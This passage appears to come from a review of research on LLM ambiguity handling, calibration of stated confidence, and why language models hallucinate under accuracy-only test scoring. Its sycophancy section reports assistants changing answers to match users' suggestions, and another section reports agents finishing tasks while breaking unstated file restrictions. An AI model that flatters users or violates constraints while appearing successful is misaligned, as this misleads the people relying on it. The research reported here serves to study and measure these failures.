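Current models also did well when the record showed both plans. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol named what the question had left open in every answer that counted. Giving both plans avoids an extra turn, and with only two it is arguably better than asking which one is meant. Column order still affected the replies. Of the 145 answers that gave both plans, 130 put the plan from the first column first, and swapping the columns changed which plan came first in 61 of 84 matched pairs.

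Other questions depended on facts about the investor. If the investor lives outside India, the fund must withhold tax on one sale, which reduces the payment from 552,835 to 536,350 rupees. When the researchers removed the investor's residence from the profile, Gemini 3.1 Pro assumed the investor lived in India and gave the higher figure. The newest models looked up such facts without being asked when they were available. Chatbots face a similar problem when patients describe their symptoms incompletely, but usually have no profile to check.

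Yadav and colleagues chose some of the models and cases because they had already produced failures, so the results show how these errors arise but not how common they are. One open model gave fewer wrong answers when it first had to state what the question asked for and what each data field measured, mostly because it then asked the user questions more often.

### Agents with incomplete instructions

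An agent, meaning a model that carries out a task in several steps with software tools, can do more damage with a wrong guess than a chatbot can. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks and wrote six incomplete versions of each, making the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. In one task, the agent was told to give the number of lines in a file. In an ambiguous version it was told to give a suitable summary, and in another version it was given the file's name but not told what to produce. Five models, each running in four software frameworks, attempted every complete and incomplete version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

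| What was unclear | Main effect compared with complete instructions |
|---|---|
| Goal | Completion fell by 57 percentage points |
| Context, such as which data source to use | Agents used about 66,600 more tokens (word fragments) per run |
| Constraints, such as which files are off limits | Completion fell by 2 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73 points |

The result for constraints is the most worrying, because an agent can break a restriction and still finish the job and appear successful. But the researchers scored each run against the full set of restrictions, including those they had removed from the instructions, so the 73-point fall doesn't mean that agents ignored rules they knew. An agent that read a forbidden file might have had no way of knowing that it was forbidden.

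Completion rates for tasks with unclear goals also need careful interpretation, because some agents reasonably stopped to ask for the missing information and left the task unfinished when nobody replied. The researchers estimated the effect of a reply by replacing each run that contained a request with the same model's average result on the complete version of the task. By this estimate, replies would allow agents to finish many of these tasks but would not prevent most constraint violations. The replacement affects only runs in which the agent asked, and an agent that sees a clear way to reach the goal has little reason to ask whether an unstated rule forbids it. Users can therefore prevent more violations by stating restrictions at the start than by relying on the agent to ask about them.

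### Questions that assume something false

Unlike CO-OP, a language model has no complete database for checking a question's assumptions. In *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021) examined the unanswerable questions in Natural Questions and attributed about 21% of them to unverifiable assumptions. People preferred replies that explained the failed assumption to replies that only said the question was unanswerable.

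Kim and colleagues proposed a system that would list a question's assumptions, check each one and explain any that failed. Checking was the hardest step. For the question in their title, "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?", the system would have to establish that no linguist did, and an encyclopedia is unlikely to include that fact.

Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) found false presuppositions in about 25% of the questions they collected from an online forum for *CREPE*. For instance, someone who asks how anything can move if every action has an equal and opposite reaction assumes that both forces act on the same object. The systems they tested were moderately good at identifying assumptions but struggled to judge whether those assumptions were true. The 25% is not comparable with the 21%, which is a share of unanswerable searches only. People also use such forums to ask about things that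 puzzle them, often because they have assumed something false.

Later models still had this weakness. Dahl and colleagues found that GPT-4 supplied years for Supreme Court overrulings that never happened. The weakness is less obvious in the fund questions from the study by Yadav and colleagues. A user who asks for the net inflow assumes that the data contain it, and a model that labels another figure "net inflow" answers as if that were true.

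The researchers gave each field a name that described what it measured, to see whether models would then notice the mismatch. For three small models, the number of mislabeled answers fell from 42 to 10 out of 54 when the record was about a different company, fund, plan or method. It fell only from 59 to 57 out of 72 when the record held a figure closely related to the one requested, such as the change in assets instead of net inflow. The clearer names helped these models reject plainly wrong assumptions but made little difference when the assumption was nearly right. These smaller errors can matter just as much. All nine answers to one question said that a category of funds had beaten the Nifty 50, a stock index. The category had returned 8.2%, more than the index without dividends (7.6%) but less than the index with dividends (8.9%), which is the benchmark that India's regulator requires.

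### Rewording the question or adding an opinion

A reliable model should give the same answer when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, gave ten small open models the same test items in several forms, with paraphrased or reordered instructions, added examples or a different framing. When the task was to judge whether a film review was positive, the gap between a model's highest and lowest accuracy was 8 points for Phi-4-mini and 50 points for Mistral-7B, which is about twice as large. Larger models' accuracy was not consistently more stable across the different forms.

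A stable score can also hide unstable answers, because a model that gets ten questions right under one wording and ten different ones right under another has the same accuracy both times. A score can also change because of how the replies are graded. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five models to reason in writing before choosing an option in a science test, average accuracy appeared to fall from 80% to 14%. The grading program read only the first character of each reply, which was now usually the start of a sentence. With a program that searched for the final choice, accuracy was 76%. All of the models had fewer than 8 billion parameters, so the results are little evidence of how the large models behind commercial chatbots respond to rewording.

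A question can also reveal what the user believes. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants of the time and found that they were more likely to give a wrong answer when the user suggested it. Ratings may be partly responsible here too, because people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views.

A model is sometimes right to change its answer when a user disagrees. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model's answer has a 60% chance of being correct, and the user favors the other. If users like this one are right 80% of the time, the probability that the model's answer is correct drops to (0.6 × 0.2)/(0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8), or about 27%, and the model should switch. If the user is only guessing, the probability stays at 60% and the model should keep its answer. A fair test of deference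 therefore has to vary how well informed the user is and check whether the model changes its answer more often for users who are usually right.

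## Stated confidence, 2022 to 2026

The methods that separate ambiguous questions from hard ones start from a model's own probabilities. These probabilities are only useful if they match how often the model is right, and they may differ from the percentage a chatbot gives when a user asks how sure it is.

### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested whether Anthropic's models could judge their own answers. The largest had 52 billion parameters, and most tests used models straight from pretraining. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest model's probabilities were well calibrated, but much less so when "none of the above" replaced the last option, because the model chose it too rarely. A model can rank listed options by comparing them, but to choose "none of the above" it has to judge whether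 each one is true.

P(True) is the probability a model assigns to its own answer being right. After the model answers a question, the researchers show it the question and its answer and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. They then read off the probability of "(A)" as the next piece of text, so the model never has to write a percentage.

With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than the model's answers overall. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped. For a question about the third US president, for instance, it might be shown Jefferson twice and Monroe, Adams and Washington once each, and then have to judge Monroe. Showing it these attempts helped less with long answers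 such as computer programs.

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the model's estimate, before it answers a question, of the probability that it will be right. Kadavath and colleagues added an output to the network and trained it on results from the model's own answers. The model answered each question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the training data included the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know", which pushed the output toward 67%. Because P(IK) forecasts success, it can be high even when the model knows little. For example, a model that responds to "Name a composite integer between 1 and 100" with a random number in that range will be right about three times in four.

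The table shows how well P(IK) worked for the largest model after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks. Discrimination here means separating the questions the model usually gets right from the rest.

| Task | Trivia only: discrimination | Trivia only: Brier score | Four tasks: discrimination | Four tasks: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 86% | 0.151 | 87% | 0.145 |
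| Arithmetic | 93% | 0.194 | 99% | 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 61% | 0.431 | 85% | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 69% | 0.164 | 88% | 0.109 |
| Math word problems | 62% | 0.200 | 75% | 0.121 |

On unfamiliar tasks, the version trained on trivia kept some discrimination but lost most of its calibration. In arithmetic, it distinguished very well between questions it could and couldn't answer, but its Brier score was worse than on trivia because its probabilities were mostly too low. When asked to supply the last word of a passage, it gave low probabilities to almost everything. Training on a task largely fixed these problems, but developers can't train a chatbot on every kind of question people will ask.

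P(IK) did change sensibly in response to one kind of prompt that was absent from training. For a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

A high P(IK) could just mean that a question is easy for models in general. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size, trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions that only it got right and 41% on those that only model B got right. Model B averaged 48% on the questions that only it got right and 41% on the others. P(IK) therefore reflected some information about each model's own knowledge, but the difference was only about six percentage points, so it probably measured mostly how difficult the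 question was.

### Three sources of a confidence figure

The simplest measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the words of its answer. This works well when the answer is a single letter. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was right on 93% of the medical exam answers to which it gave an average probability of 96%. The older GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of the answers to which it gave a similar probability. In free text, however, a model splits its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", although they are the same answer. Some companies also do not give users access to these probabilities.

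The second source is agreement among repeated answers to the same question. This works with any chatbot, but it multiplies the computation needed, and someone has to decide which answers count as the same.

The third measure is a number or phrase that the model writes, such as "90%" or "fairly sure". It is easy to obtain, and most chatbot users have no other measure of the model's confidence. But the model produces it in the same way as the rest of its text, and it may not match the other two measures. Watson's confidence, by comparison, came from a formula that IBM had fitted to the system's past results.

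### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a way to measure agreement in meaning when the wording varies:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A language model or a smaller specialized program makes this judgment.
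3. Estimate the probability of each group, either from the model's token probabilities or by counting the answers in it.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups.

Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model that was asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. It sometimes gave the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Suppose that ten answers all have different wordings, but seven mean G12C and three mean G12D. Treating each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. Grouping them by meaning gives

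−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 = 0.88 bits.

If all ten meant G12C, the entropy of the wordings would still be 3.3 bits, but the semantic entropy would be zero.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions with open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. It separated right from wrong answers with an average discrimination of 79%. Ordinary entropy scored 69%, P(True) 70%, and a classifier trained on the models' internal activity 69%. The classifier did worse on kinds of questions that were not in its training data, whereas semantic entropy needs no training.

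The program can group answers incorrectly. A model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998". The program put these in different groups because the year does not imply the day, and it wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

Semantic entropy cannot catch an error that the model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change from one attempt to the next for no good reason. A model that has learned a popular myth, such as one of those in TruthfulQA, may repeat it on every attempt.

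### Calibration before and after post-training

Post-training makes models more useful, but it often damages their calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed this on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Before post-training, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the answer options closely matched how often those options were right, but afterward the match was considerably worse.

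*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports the same pattern in six open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. Averaged over the six models, accuracy on MMLU rose from 68% before post-training to 73% after it, but calibration error rose from 6 to 22 percentage points. About 3 of those 16 points came from putting the question in the chat format that these models normally use. The increase in calibration error ranged from 5 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 36 for the smallest Gemma 3.

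Poor calibration probably results from how post-training rewards answers. Pretraining penalizes a model for every departure from the true probabilities of the next word, much as a Brier score would. Training on human preferences rewards the responses people prefer, so a model does best by putting nearly all its probability on one response. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of the same Mistral model. The version trained on preferences was badly calibrated. The original was better, as was a version trained only to imitate sample replies, a method that keeps the pretraining type of penalty.

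Some of this damage is easy to undo. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained to be helpful and harmless looked very overconfident, but raising its temperature to 2.5 largely restored its calibration on three tests. At that temperature, probabilities of 99% and 1% become 86% and 14%. This doesn't change how the model ranks the options. A user who sees only the chatbot's text cannot make this correction.

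### ConfidenceBench and other measurements from 2026

All of these calibration results concern probabilities inside the model. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested the numbers that models state. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each and kept them private so that developers could not train on them. There were 50 questions of each of four types:

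- physical scenarios, such as where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over
- calculations with several steps
- exact words from famous books, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel
- facts that a model has no way of knowing, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on April 1, 2026

Fifteen models answered every question three times and gave a whole number from 0 to 100 as the probability of being right. A volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875.

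The last column of the table shows the approximate Brier score, accuracy × (1 − accuracy), that each model would have had if it had given its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. If a model's actual score is lower, its stated confidence helped to separate right answers from wrong ones.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error (points) | Brier score with constant confidence |
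|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 6.9 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 8.6 | 0.143 |
| Volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 5.3 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 6.7 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 9.6 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 19.8 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 34.4 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues' headline finding is that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. They give that title to Claude Opus 4.6, but the two models' Brier scores are the same to three decimal places and varied by more than the difference from run to run. Calibration error is somewhat better evidence, since five models had a lower one than Gemini 3.1 Pro, although those figures also varied between runs. The last column suggests a clearer difference. Opus made more mistakes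 than Gemini but improved much more on a constant figure, so its confidence told a user more about which answers to check.

Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are the best evidence that models can be equally accurate but differ in how useful their stated confidence is. They were right equally often, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence figures were no more useful than stating 69% every time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the test, got more than half the questions right but still did worse than guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. For most of its answers, it stated either about 25% confidence or between 80% and 100%.

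The mixture of questions probably made good scores easier to get. A model can detect that it has no information about a kiosk in Madrid. If it states 25% on all such questions, it separates them from the calculations, which most models get right. Strong models stated about 25% on the unknowable questions, although they picked the correct option well over a quarter of the time. The scoring also treated a refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, which is well calibrated by design. This mattered most for GPT-5 Nano, which refused 19% of the questions, often because of copyright.

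Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested two newer models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, on 99 trivia questions. The confidence stated with the answer had a discrimination of 96% for DeepSeek and 94% for Sonnet. Agreement with three further answers to the same question had a discrimination of only 77% for DeepSeek and 79% for Sonnet. All three further answers repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. With so few errors, one or two different answers could change these percentages noticeably.

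The answer key also contained mistakes. DeepSeek and Sonnet scored 86% and 88% against it. Meyer and colleagues then checked every apparent error by hand, which raised the scores to 91% and 92%. In one case, the key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, and a model had correctly answered eight. Such mistakes make a model look overconfident when it is rightly sure of its answer.

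Both results are much more favorable to stated confidence than the older research on small models, but the confidence a model stated still depended on how the researchers asked for it. When they kept the answer fixed and reworded the request, for example by asking for the chance that the answer was wrong, the stated confidence changed by 4 to 8 points on average. Rewording alone moved between 4% and 9% of answers across an 80% confidence threshold.

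### Where the stated number comes from

Researchers study how a model produces its confidence figure by looking at its activations, the thousands of numbers it computes at each step as it processes text. A probe is a set of weights, fitted on examples, that turns the activations into a single score. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations.

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026), one probe estimated how often a model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts. The prompt asked only for an answer and didn't mention confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual success rate. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. Both probes worked, but they used almost unrelated directions. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions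 and 0 for directions at right angles, was below 0.04 at every layer.

Miao and Ungar tested whether they could change the stated number. They built a separate confidence direction by subtracting a model's average activations when it stated low confidence from its average when it stated high confidence, then added this direction to the activations while the model was stating its confidence. On competition math problems, Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence was 45% without this intervention, 86% with the strongest push upward and 18% with the strongest push downward.

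Stated confidence could still be related to correctness despite the near-zero similarity, because scores along two perpendicular directions can rise and fall together from question to question. Miao and Ungar also defined the accuracy and confidence directions using differences in average activations instead of probes. The similarity then reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply. They conclude that reasoning about the problem interferes with the confidence signal.

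In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise its confidence in wrong answers. A model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. When the model was confident in a wrong answer, they replaced that answer in the transcript with the correct one and had the model rate its confidence again. In some cases, the model was less confident in the correct answer than in the wrong one. For those cases, they compared the activations from the two ratings to find which components had raised the first one.

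These were mostly in the middle and later layers and were largely the same across three sets of questions. Removing 3,000 of the network's more than 500,000 connections reduced the model's preference for high over low numbers in these cases by 74% to 79%. Adjusting the ten most important components in Qwen2.5-3B reduced its calibration error on questions about people, films and similar subjects from 49 to 11 points.

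The same kind of repair appeared to work even better in Llama 3.2 3B, where one version cut the calibration error from 57 to 2 points, with a Brier score of 0.161. But these two scores can't show whether the repaired confidence would help a user find the errors, because a model that was right 20% of the time and stated 20% for every answer would have a calibration error of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16.

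Miao and Ungar used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues used two models with 3 billion and repeated part of the work on one with 7 billion. Neither experiment establishes that the largest models work the same way. They may work differently, since the confidence levels that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 state separate right answers from wrong ones far better than those of small models usually do.

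### Unreported knowledge or imitation of people

One interpretation of these results is that models have more information about their errors than their stated confidence conveys. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence in 98% of its trivia answers, and its stated confidence had a discrimination of 55%, barely better than chance. A probe of its activations reached up to 84% on the same questions. Cacioli also describes work by Kumaran and others, who found that models compute a confidence estimate while answering, store it, and retrieve it when asked.

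But a probe learns from an answer key that the model does not have. Its success shows that the activations contain information about correctness, though this could mostly reflect how hard the question is, as with P(IK). It does not follow that the model has judged its own answer and withheld that judgment.

Another interpretation is that models imitate how people talk when they state a percentage. People who answer a question usually sound sure, and the training text contains plenty of "I'm 90% sure" and very little "I'm 35% sure". Measurements by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues offer some support for this. Before post-training, when it had only learned to predict text, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had a calibration error of 4 points when they measured P(True) and 52 points when it stated a percentage for the same answers. Human preferences in post-training therefore can't explain the gap.

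Their main experiment also fits this interpretation. They showed each post-trained model an answer either as its own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be correct. The models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared to be their own, by an average of 16 points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases such as "somewhat high". The models could have learned this from their training text, since people tend to stand by what they have just said. They could also have learned it from post-training, which rewards a helpful assistant for sounding sure.

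For small models, the evidence favors a combination of the two explanations. Their activations contain useful information about correctness, but the models make little use of it when they state a percentage and follow habits of speech instead. Post-training can also damage the internal measure. The smallest Gemma 3's calibration error for P(True) rose from 2 to 65 points after post-training, so bad percentages do not always come from failing to report a good internal estimate.

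The newest large models give lower confidence numbers when they are wrong, so imitation of confident people alone poorly explains their behavior. They could still be imitating people who sound less sure about obscure subjects. To rule this out, researchers would have to repeat Kadavath and colleagues' comparison using the confidence numbers that models state, and check whether two models that know different things lower their confidence on different questions.

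### What prompting and training have achieved

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues based a prompting method on the models' preference for their own answers. They presented a model's answer as if the user had suggested it, which reduced calibration error by an average of 10 points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 26 for phrases. However, they asked about all four options of each question, and three of those are wrong. Anything that lowers confidence in every option will improve calibration on such a test, so the method may help less with the answers a model would actually give.

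Training can target calibration directly. Damani and colleagues' reward, described earlier, subtracts a Brier term from the points for a correct answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B with this reward reduced its calibration error but did not improve its discrimination. The model still stated only a few high confidence values. Its accuracy fell by 39.1% from an easier set of math problems to a harder one, but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

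Wang and colleagues trace this to how reinforcement learning works. The model tries out responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so a confidence level that the model rarely states has few chances to be rewarded. Before training, fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%. The model can therefore improve its calibration by switching among the few high numbers it already uses, without learning which answers are wrong.

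Wang and colleagues' remedy is a preliminary round of training on sample responses with a wide range of confidence figures. The model answers each question 50 times. The target confidence for each answer is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100% if the answer is right, or 0% if it is wrong. If the model solves a problem 40% of the time, the target is 70% for its right answers and 20% for its wrong ones, so the average target is still 40% (0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20%). Wang and colleagues report that adding this round improved both calibration and discrimination for five training methods on 16 tests, while accuracy stayed similar.

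Cacioli's attempt to train Gemma 3 4B failed for a related reason. He had the model answer each question ten times and trained it to state a confidence based on how many answers were right. His registered plan kept only questions whose most common answer was correct. This left almost no examples of low confidence, and discrimination fell from 55% to 51%. When he put the other questions back, discrimination rose to 77%.

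This second result was unplanned, and Cacioli says it needs replication. The model had learned to state a confidence of either 5% or 95% for almost every answer. It was right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%. Its accuracy on trivia also fell from 57% to 50%, so users would get better warnings about wrong answers but also more wrong answers.

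## Guessing or declining to answer, 2024 to 2026

A model can have a useful estimate of its own confidence and still answer when that estimate is low. In November 2025, researchers asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said it didn't know or asked where the user had seen the abbreviation.

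Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, attribute such answers to pretraining, which makes some false statements almost unavoidable, and to post-training, which fails to remove them because most tests reward guessing. The paper is the *Nature* version of their 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

### Why pretraining produces false statements

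The first part of the argument compares answering a question with an easier task, which is to look at a finished statement and judge whether it is valid. Half of the statements in this imagined test are valid and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can take the test if a statement counts as "judged valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

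error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ.

|V| is the number of valid responses. To find δ, take the statements above the cutoff and compare their total probability in the model with their total probability in the training text.

A model with no information about someone's birthday might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as invalid. The true date makes up half the test, so the model misclassifies 50% of it. δ is 0 because no date is above the cutoff. The formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

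A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, and the formula allows for this through δ. If people in the training text gave a date 80% of the time and said "I don't know" 20% of the time, this model would give "I don't know" a probability of 100% instead of 20%. δ would be the difference, 80%, which is large enough to cancel the rest of the bound. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict its training text better just by scaling some probabilities up or down. But post-training can teach a model to decline more often than people in the training text do, so the bound places little constraint on a model after post-training.

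### Facts that appear only once

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a model's hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. In Kalai and colleagues' example, if 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should give false answers to at least 20% of birthday questions. This holds even if the training text contains no errors.

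The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of people whose birthday appears only once. If the text continued, about 20% of the next mentions would be of people who had not come up before. A model trained on the first 1,000 mentions can't work out these new people's birthdays, so if it gives dates for them as readily as the text does, nearly all of those dates will be wrong. The number of facts that appear once therefore indicates how many facts are missing, even if the model remembers all 200 that do appear once.

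The full theorem also subtracts some corrections, including one of (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* for *N* training examples. With a million examples, this correction is about 12 percentage points, which reduces the guaranteed 20% to about 8%. With 100 million examples, the guaranteed figure is 18%. The theorem assumes that users ask the same kinds of questions, in the same proportions, as the training text contains.

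The bound fits the fact that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since capitals appear many times in the training text. However, the bound does not explain why models invent references to books and articles, even though most real ones appear repeatedly on web pages, résumés and publication lists. Kalai and colleagues attribute these errors to the way a network stores information, which is less reliable than a database of titles.

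They illustrate this second kind of error with an old type of program that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". The program uses only "out of", so it must give the same probabilities for the next word in both sentences. On average it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. Current models use much more of the preceding text, but their trouble counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK has a similar cause, because they process fragments of words instead of letters.

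### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to decline whenever it lacks a fact. The second part of the argument is that developers have done this less than they could because they compete on tests scored by accuracy, where a wrong answer scores no worse than declining. If tests instead gave one point for each correct answer and deducted three for each error, answering would raise a model's expected score only when it was more than 75% confident.

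Kalai and colleagues checked ten tests used on popular leaderboards, including SWE-bench for programming and Humanity's Last Exam for academic knowledge. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies from 1 to 10. The grading instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations, so an invented answer can score higher than "I don't know" on WildBench too.

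Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but this doesn't remove the incentive to guess. A model that got every question wrong and stated 0% confidence each time would have a calibration error of zero.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how often a model gives a wrong answer rather than declining. When Wei and colleagues introduced SimpleQA in 2024, GPT-4o answered 38% of the questions correctly and 61% incorrectly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 29% correctly and 36% incorrectly, and declined the other 35%. GPT-4o was more accurate, but its net score (the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect) was −23, compared with −7 for Claude.

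Kalai and colleagues ran the same test on two later OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. They asked the questions first alone, then with an instruction to always make a best guess. The table gives the results in percent.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
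| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

When given only the question, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini scores higher if each wrong answer is penalized by more than 0.08 points. The lower half of the table shows that GPT-5-mini could answer at least as many questions correctly as o4-mini, and that its accuracy was lower only because it declined to answer some of them. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini gave 5.8 more right answers per 100 questions and 55.9 more wrong ones, so only about one in eleven of these extra answers was right.

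### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to the questions of existing tests, which the *Nature* paper calls an open rubric. In one version, a model loses three points for an error, and in another, it earns 75% of the credit for a right answer if it declines. The two create the same incentive, because subtracting 0.75 from every score and multiplying by 4 turns the second version's scores for a right answer, declining and an error (1, 0.75 and 0) into the first version's (1, 0 and −3). If errors carry no penalty, the question includes an instruction to guess. A single model could then compete on accuracy and show that it declines when errors carry a larger penalty.

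They tried this on SimpleQA with four models and a simple way to reduce errors. The model answers a question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it declines to answer. The next table shows the results of this check when the question contained no scoring rule. Subtracting each model's net score from its accuracy gives the number of wrong answers.

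| Per 100 questions | Right | Right with check | Wrong | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

In every model, the check removed mostly wrong answers. Between 19% (GPT-5) and 34% (Gemini) of the answers it removed were right, so it is worth using once the penalty for an error is a little over half a point. But it also lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it.

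When the rule was stated, the version with the check scored higher at every penalty, including zero. At zero, however, the check would have been pointless, so the researchers replaced it with a step in which the model picks the better of its two answers, and accuracy rose by only one or two points. The extra computation can therefore improve scores with or without a penalty, though through different procedures.

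Stating the rule helped even without the check. When the question stated a one-point penalty for errors, the net score rose from 5 to 18 for GPT-5 and from 2 to 22 for Grok 4, with smaller gains for Gemini and Claude. But at stated penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question. They generally declined more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly often enough, as one would expect if they overestimate their chances of being right.

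### Objections to the argument and the proposal

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a penalty when they ask a question. A model could learn to decline when the prompt mentions points and keep guessing when it doesn't. They also say that only a test without a stated scoring rule could measure whether a model treats a mistake about an elevator's weight limit as more serious than one about an acronym without being told to.

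Sorting replies into right, wrong and declined also makes it hard to credit a useful hedge. The grading instructions for AA-Omniscience include an example where the reply to a question about who proposed a philosophical thought experiment is "I don't know", followed by two possibilities, Alvin Goldman and Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct. The reply would probably save the user some time, but it counts as declining and earns no credit.

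In *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* (2025), Xing, a mathematician at the University of Sheffield, argued that people would stop using a chatbot that said "I don't know" to as many as 30% of their questions. That might be true, but test results are a poor guide to how often a careful chatbot would have to decline. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of the questions in SimpleQA, which were chosen to be hard for models. People mostly ask about better-known things, and a chatbot with a search tool can look up many of the lesser-known ones.

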